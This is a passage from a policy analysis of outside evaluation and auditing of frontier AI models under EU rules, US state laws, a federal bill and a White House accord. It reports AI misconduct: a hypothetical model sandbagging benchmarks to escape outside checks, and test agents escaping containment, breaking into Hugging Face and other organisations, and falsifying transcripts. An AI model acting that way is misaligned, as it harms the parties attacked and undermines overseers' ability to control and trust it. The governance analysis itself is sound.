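The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the same risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and no known change in its design, behaviour or safeguards may materially increase the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full assessment. The company must also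 understand well how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because companies usually release one to beat their previous scores. The exemption is more useful for smaller versions. But a model that sandbags on the benchmarks could look no more capable than its predecessor, and then no outsider would have to check it.

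The second exemption applies if a company searched early for a qualified evaluator and still could not appoint one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses the exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable since specialists are scarce, but a company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor terms. The AI Office can look into this, since the company has to explain in a report how it met the conditions.

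That document, the Model Report, must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The report includes:

- the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and how it decided to proceed;
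- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- a description of the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received.

Outside evaluators may instead tell the AI Office directly what access they had. If a company claims that independent tests support its release, the AI Office can therefore check whether the testers had enough access to justify their conclusions.

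After release, a company that signs must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' chains of thought where available. The first exemption applies here too. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

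The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a company must send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI learned of its models' role in the Hugging Face attack on July 20. If the reporting commitment covers incidents during testing, its first report would have been due by July 25.

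### What a company gains by signing

A company can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must devise their own way to show that they meet them. Signing also gives the AI Office a detailed list of commitments to check, and the Commission takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

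Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Commission can still demand information and access from Meta, because the AI Act gives it those powers.

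### Microsoft's objection

In February 2025, while the Code was in its second draft, Microsoft sent the German economy ministry a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. Germany's lobby register lists it under Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that this went far beyond existing norms, in which companies chose a few assessors and gave them access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise alternatives after release, such as external research and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

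Microsoft described existing practice accurately, but its description is a weak argument against the rule because testers often had too little time to support strong conclusions. Bug bounties can reveal individual flaws, but they cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold.

Microsoft's concern about security is more convincing, and the final Code addresses much of it. The final chapter calls for "adequate" access and doesn't use the word "non-restrictive". Outside evaluators must have security protocols and, if they need access to commercial secrets, must agree to protect them. The chapter lists bug bounties among its examples of monitoring after release. The drafters still kept the requirements for time, computing power and engineering support.

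Microsoft was writing more than a year before Regulation 2026/1755. The security objection would be stronger under the regulation, because a regulator that held copies of several companies' weights would be an attractive target for thieves. The requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation partly answers this objection. In most cases, the Commission could also avoid the problem by running its tests on the provider's own servers.

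### The first requests for information

By early September, the Commission had used its new powers to ask selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The Commission did not name these developers, and it left out some that it had already been in close dialogue with. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The answers could show the AI Office how much access outside evaluators receive.

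In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records that the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped human control. Experts there raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

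Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The regulation lets the Commission request information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings, so opening them would not give it any more access. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, it can also keep a model off the market before proceedings open, if it finds initial evidence of an infringement. Formal proceedings start the process that can end in a fine. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings, the company gets at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission has five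 years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

None of these reports mentions a demand for access to a model under Article 92. The AI Office may not have the staff to use that power much. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that information requests "on their own are not enough" to enforce the Act. METR's experience supports this view, because Anthropic's mistake about training pressure emerged only after a follow-up question. A regulator that sends questionnaires to many companies needs enough specialists to notice which answers require follow-up.

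### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Both incidents under investigation happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives both sides' arguments as they appeared in Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

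A Commission official answered that it will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. That is a good reason for some law to apply, but it doesn't show that the Act does. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an unplanned break-in.

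The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On that reading, a company could break the law by assessing the risks of an internal test badly, even if the model never escaped. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, contains similar language, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models.

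The Commission appears to have treated one earlier escape as reportable. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required.

The Commission may have a stronger case for some of the models in the Hugging Face attack than for others. A small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so an exclusion for models not yet on the market fits it poorly. OpenAI can answer that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and for that model the text of the exclusion supports Scannell. If the courts agree with him, the Commission might have no right to the records of an internal experiment in which an unreleased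 model attacked another company, even though it could demand the weights of a public chatbot.

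## Laws that give private auditors a right of access

In Europe, a public authority can demand access. American lawmakers have instead tried requiring developers to open their records to private auditors that the developers hire. Illinois was the first state to enact such a duty for frontier developers, with audits starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would create a stronger federal duty, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors even without a legal requirement.

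### Publication without an audit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. A group of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

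The two laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

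Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that neither law requires an audit. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they decide how much outside assessment to describe. An outsider in California can compare a company's published framework with its published reports, but has no right to see the records behind either.

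| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
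| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside child safety audits, under a law signed in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two other new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

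### Who must have an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law uses the same thresholds as California and New York.

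The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the $500 million threshold, so a small AI laboratory inside a large corporation needs an audit even if it sells almost nothing. An independent company with $400 million in revenue doesn't need one, however capable its model is.

The law is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. Under an earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the original developer would not have been responsible for a version made by an unrelated company, and that company would have had the duties itself if it met the definition. Legislators left both provisions out of the final definition but kept the draft's wording on audits. The final law still adds the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. A large company that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model could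 therefore have a model above the threshold, and would have to argue that it had not "trained" one.

The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act. Under that section a large developer must:

- publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including dangerous-capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use;
- follow the framework;
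- publish a report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The audit does not cover all of the Act's requirements, although Latham & Watkins describe it as covering them in general. It leaves out the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor would still learn something about how a company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe this.

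Because this is a compliance audit, an auditor could fault a framework for leaving out one of the ten subjects but would have no clear basis for objecting if it covered all ten badly.

### What the Illinois auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. An auditor could therefore read the passages the developer redacted from its risk assessments and compare them with the public text. The auditor could also easily justify requests for test logs and minutes of release decisions.

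The law does not mention staff or systems. An auditor who wanted to interview the engineer who ran a test, or to rerun the test, would have to persuade the developer that "materials" covers this. The auditor could argue for interviews because they must assess in their report whether the company has given its senior safety staff real power, which documents may not show. The developer could reply that the law requires it only to hand over documents.

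To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may impose security protocols. The law gives these examples:

- limits on taking notes;
- limits on copying, keeping or removing materials;
- review only on the developer's premises;
- confidentiality requirements.

An auditor can check 40 release approvals in a reading room, but searching thousands of agent transcripts requires software, and probably copies of the files on a machine that the developer provides. The law doesn't require the protocols to be proportionate or to leave the audit workable, and it has no procedure for settling disputes about them. A protocol that made the audit impossible would presumably breach the duty to give access, but a court might have to decide that.

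It is uncertain whether a developer could be penalized for refusing to give an auditor a file. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to have an audit performed "as required", publishes a non-compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Withholding a file from the auditor is not one of these grounds, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the law required.

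The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result.

### What the auditor reports, and to whom

The signed report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the names of the people who took part in the audit;
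- any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed.

A reader might infer from the last item that an auditor had seen only documents, but the law does not explicitly require the auditor to list what the developer refused to provide.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report itself, the developer must show it to them, again with redactions. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it removes.

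The Illinois government can therefore end up knowing less than the private auditor. If the auditor finds that a company skipped a test of its filters, the company could redact that paragraph because it reveals a weakness in them. Officials would see that something was missing and read a general justification. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit, but they did not give officials a right to demand one. The European Union's code of practice is much stricter, since the AI Office normally receives signatories' Model Reports unredacted.

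The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. Investigators looking into an incident in 2031 may therefore still be able to read what an auditor wrote in 2028.

### The federal bill and its two layers

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a stand-alone version of part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

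The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the previous 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
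| AI development spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Limits on the developer's security protocols | None stated beyond the purposes they may serve | Reasonable, and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
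| Duty to report limits on access | None stated | Yes |

The federal bill would require an audit only if a developer met both of its financial tests, so it would cover a somewhat different set of companies than Illinois does. A company that earned $200 million a year and had spent $3 billion on AI would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. One that earned $600 million a year but had spent only $800 million over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would need neither audit, even if it was running a dangerous model internally.

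The bill would also let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it would create, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Congress would have to lower them itself if cheaper training allowed smaller companies to build dangerous models.

### Access under the federal bill

For both layers, the developer would have to provide timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and all other information reasonably necessary for the work. Personnel and systems are the important additions compared with Illinois. An auditor could ask to speak to the officer who approved a release. Even the European Commission has no express power to demand such an interview under the rules for evaluating models. The bill doesn't define "systems", but the word would most naturally include the models and the internal tools that staff use to monitor them.

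In a compliance audit, the developer may impose the same kinds of security protocol as in Illinois, with the same examples. The limits are stricter for protocols imposed on an IVO, which must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the only purposes listed are protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer that wanted to ban note-taking would have to show that a milder rule would not protect its secrets.

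An IVO must describe in its report any material limitation on its scope, access or information. For example, if a company lets an IVO query its newest model but not fine-tune it, and the IVO considers this a material limitation, the IVO must report the refusal to the government regulator, which can order another assessment. A compliance auditor would have to describe only its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, as in Illinois.

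Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that denied an IVO access to its records for 30 days could owe $30 million. That is far more than Illinois could collect for a first violation, but small for the companies concerned. It would be 0.15% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, whereas the European Commission can fine a company up to 3%.

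### How continuing assessment would work

The IVO would decide how often to report, with six months as the longest permitted gap. Each report would start a fixed sequence:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
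4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report.

The developer and the government receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the final text before the government sees it. The Under Secretary and the federal attorney general can also ask for the unredacted supporting materials.

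The bill is less consistent about compliance audits. One provision gives federal officials only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, as in Illinois. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish in redacted form under the same section. The second provision appears to cover the published audit report, which would give the Under Secretary the full text, but a developer could argue that the first prevails because it deals specifically with audits.

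If an IVO concluded between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. A new model ability could trigger such a report, as could the discovery that the developer had given the government inaccurate information. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident or to check whether others could reproduce an IVO's findings.

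If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

This goes well beyond a yearly check of the files. A report every six months is still slow for companies that release several models a year, but the supplementary reports and required ongoing monitoring partly make up for that. The assessment explicitly covers internal use, so it would include a research model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

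The standard that an IVO applies is harder to defend. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a model with $10 billion in anticipated benefits and a one-in-200 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $5 billion. Many people would consider that chance of such a disaster intolerable whatever the benefits. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which testers of dangerous abilities have little experience of doing. The bill gives no method for weighing deaths against economic gains.

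The assessments would not start soon, either. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one received its licence. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring an IVO.

### Incidents in which nobody is hurt

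The state and federal texts differ on which incidents a developer must report. In Illinois, losing control of a frontier model or having its weights stolen is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights would be reportable even if it caused neither.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but there were no reports of injuries. Under the Illinois definition, the attack would probably count as an incident only if the models had used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents did falsify their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether that met the rest of the condition.

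Under the federal bill, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting if the models were above the computing threshold. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but an unplanned break-in at another company is close to the term's ordinary meaning. On July 20, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so its report would have been due by July 23, the day Obernolte introduced the bill.

An auditor can use incident reports as evidence independent of the company's framework. If the law requires reports only when somebody has died or been injured, the auditor will have few to compare with the company's account of its own safety.

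### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The bill's description of auditing includes any duty to give outsiders access to a model, its weights, training data, source code or evaluation results. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems.

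This would probably end the Illinois audit, but the word "new" leaves some doubt. Companies would argue that "new" covers every duty beyond the federal ones. A state could answer that duties already in force when Congress acted are not new. California would have the best case because SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Illinois would have a weaker case if Congress acted before 2028.

State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident and assessment reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. Illinois would lose an audit whose full findings its officials have no right to see, and could gain access to six-monthly reports on the largest companies. But it would also lose the power to fix the federal rules if they turned out to be weak, and the bill sets no date for returning that power. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan put forward in June would have overridden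 state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group still complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits. A developer can then follow those federal rules instead, but breaking them violates Illinois law. This would spare companies a second audit while still letting the state require more than Congress does.

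The bill's prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues write that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) still described a federal standard as a possible result of the November midterm elections. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

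### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred promises from companies to legislation. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. According to Lau and colleagues, each company promised to adopt internal controls, set up an oversight team and hire an outside auditor, whose findings an independent committee would examine.

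At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The Straits Times describes the standards as voluntary in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

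The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan lists what each company has now promised:

| Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A team of the company's own staff that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
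| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and well before the FRONTIER Act could require them. Companies that also fall under SB 315 could use the first audits to learn which records auditors ask for and which security protocols hinder their work.

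The promises, as Stan lists them, do not specify what the auditors may see, what they must report or who will read their reports. Each company can settle those questions in its contract with the auditor, and a company could have met the December deadline by hiring a firm to read its published framework. The accord gives auditors no legal claim to records that a company refuses to share. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies.

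Another difficulty is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for their safety controls. During that month, an auditor could check a company against its existing framework or help make the new standards testable. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge the company against the auditor's own work.

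## Who may test and who sees the findings

An auditor with access to every record can still reach the wrong verdict if they don't understand the records or have a reason to please the company. The White House accord leaves both problems to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The objection is sound, even though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and might gain from stricter rules on who may conduct them.

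### Competence

Few people have all the skills an AI audit needs. A financial auditor could confirm that a company ran its hacking tests before release and obtained the right signature, but might not notice that staff had given the model too few attempts. A security researcher would probably notice that, but might accept an approval written after the release. Desai argues that neither kind of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

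The title of auditor is currently a poor guide to a person's skills. The British government, in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, named quality, skills and access to information among the AI assurance market's main challenges. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

Some outside testers only add expertise or staff to a developer's own assessment, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "supplementation". This can improve the developer's tests, but it doesn't independently verify the developer's claims.

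### What independence consists of

A tester's independence depends on at least five things: who owns it, who pays it, who chooses it, where its staff have worked or hope to work, and who controls publication of the findings.

Ownership is the easiest tie between AI companies and evaluators to regulate. The AI Evaluator Forum says in its open letter that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Its standard AEF-1 is narrower. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, it prohibits control by the company under evaluation but only requires disclosure of a competitor's stake. A tester partly owned by a competitor might be too harsh instead of too lenient. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had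 invested in 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Excluding every firm with a small investment from a rival would further reduce the already scarce supply of specialists, but readers should know about the investment.

Rules on payment usually forbid fees that depend on the findings, but a tester with a fixed fee may still worry about losing next year's contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

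Testers can also depend on companies for access. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, acknowledged that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of its judgement calls. But someone from Redwood Research, commenting on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the group. An organisation that does most of its research without developers' help can more easily risk offending them.

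Letting a company choose its tester can bias results even if every tester is honest. Suppose ten auditors study the same framework, and three sincerely consider it adequate while seven do not. A company that knows their views can hire one of the three, and the public will see a favourable verdict that most of the auditors would reject. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is an overstatement, because government institutes also test models, but it fairly describes most private assessment.

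Employment rules often cover only current jobs. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left a company or are discussing a job there. During METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question. METR disclosed the talks to readers anyway, and Bak-Coleman draws on that disclosure. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

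A four-year ban on testing former employers would exclude many people who understand frontier models, so requiring testers to disclose past jobs is a better rule. Job negotiations are different, because a tester who is negotiating with the company being tested has a direct personal reason to please it, and can avoid that conflict by postponing the negotiations or leaving the evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be free to publish, with full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering findings. None of the 12 frameworks SaferAI scored promised such editorial freedom.

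### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants hired and paid their own auditors. The rules for auditors looked strict. Team members needed relevant degrees, the regulator had to recertify each team every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

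The system still worked badly. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the required readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample had 473 plants. They randomly placed about half under new rules, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

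1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

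Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found such readings at 19%.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the new rules, the gap was 81% smaller, at about 5 points. Plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

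Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

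### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The Gujarat market was unusually corrupt. There is no comparable evidence that AI testers invent results, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have often been critical. An AI version of the reform would therefore probably reduce false reporting less than it did in Gujarat. But the incentives are similar when a company chooses and pays its own tester, and the trial shows that certification and limits on repeat contracts may not be enough to counter them.

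Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more, so auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord once would cost $6 million or somewhat more. A levy on the companies could cover this, and the sum is small for businesses of their size.

Random assignment would be harder with frontier developers than it was in the trial, where 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the first year. Suppose only four firms are qualified to audit these developers, and each has a conflict of interest with two of the six companies. On average, fewer than three firms would be eligible for each company. Some might lack the right specialists, since an expert in biological weapons can't necessarily judge a test of hacking ability. An authority could still choose among the eligible firms, which would at least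 stop companies from hiring the most lenient one.

Back-checks suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. Two laboratories can use the same method to measure smoke from the same chimney, but two honest AI testers may get different scores because one is better at bringing out a model's abilities or because the developer changed the model between tests. If testers earned more for matching a second team, they might stop looking for unusual problems. A second auditor could more easily check whether release approvals exist, or repeat a fixed test on a preserved version of the model.

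Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. That threat probably explains why better audits led to cleaner factories. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements. An accurate but unfavourable audit might therefore change nothing.

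### Licensing testers

American lawmakers have focused on who may call themselves an auditor. The descriptions of the state laws below come from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about testers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, not yet law | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs |
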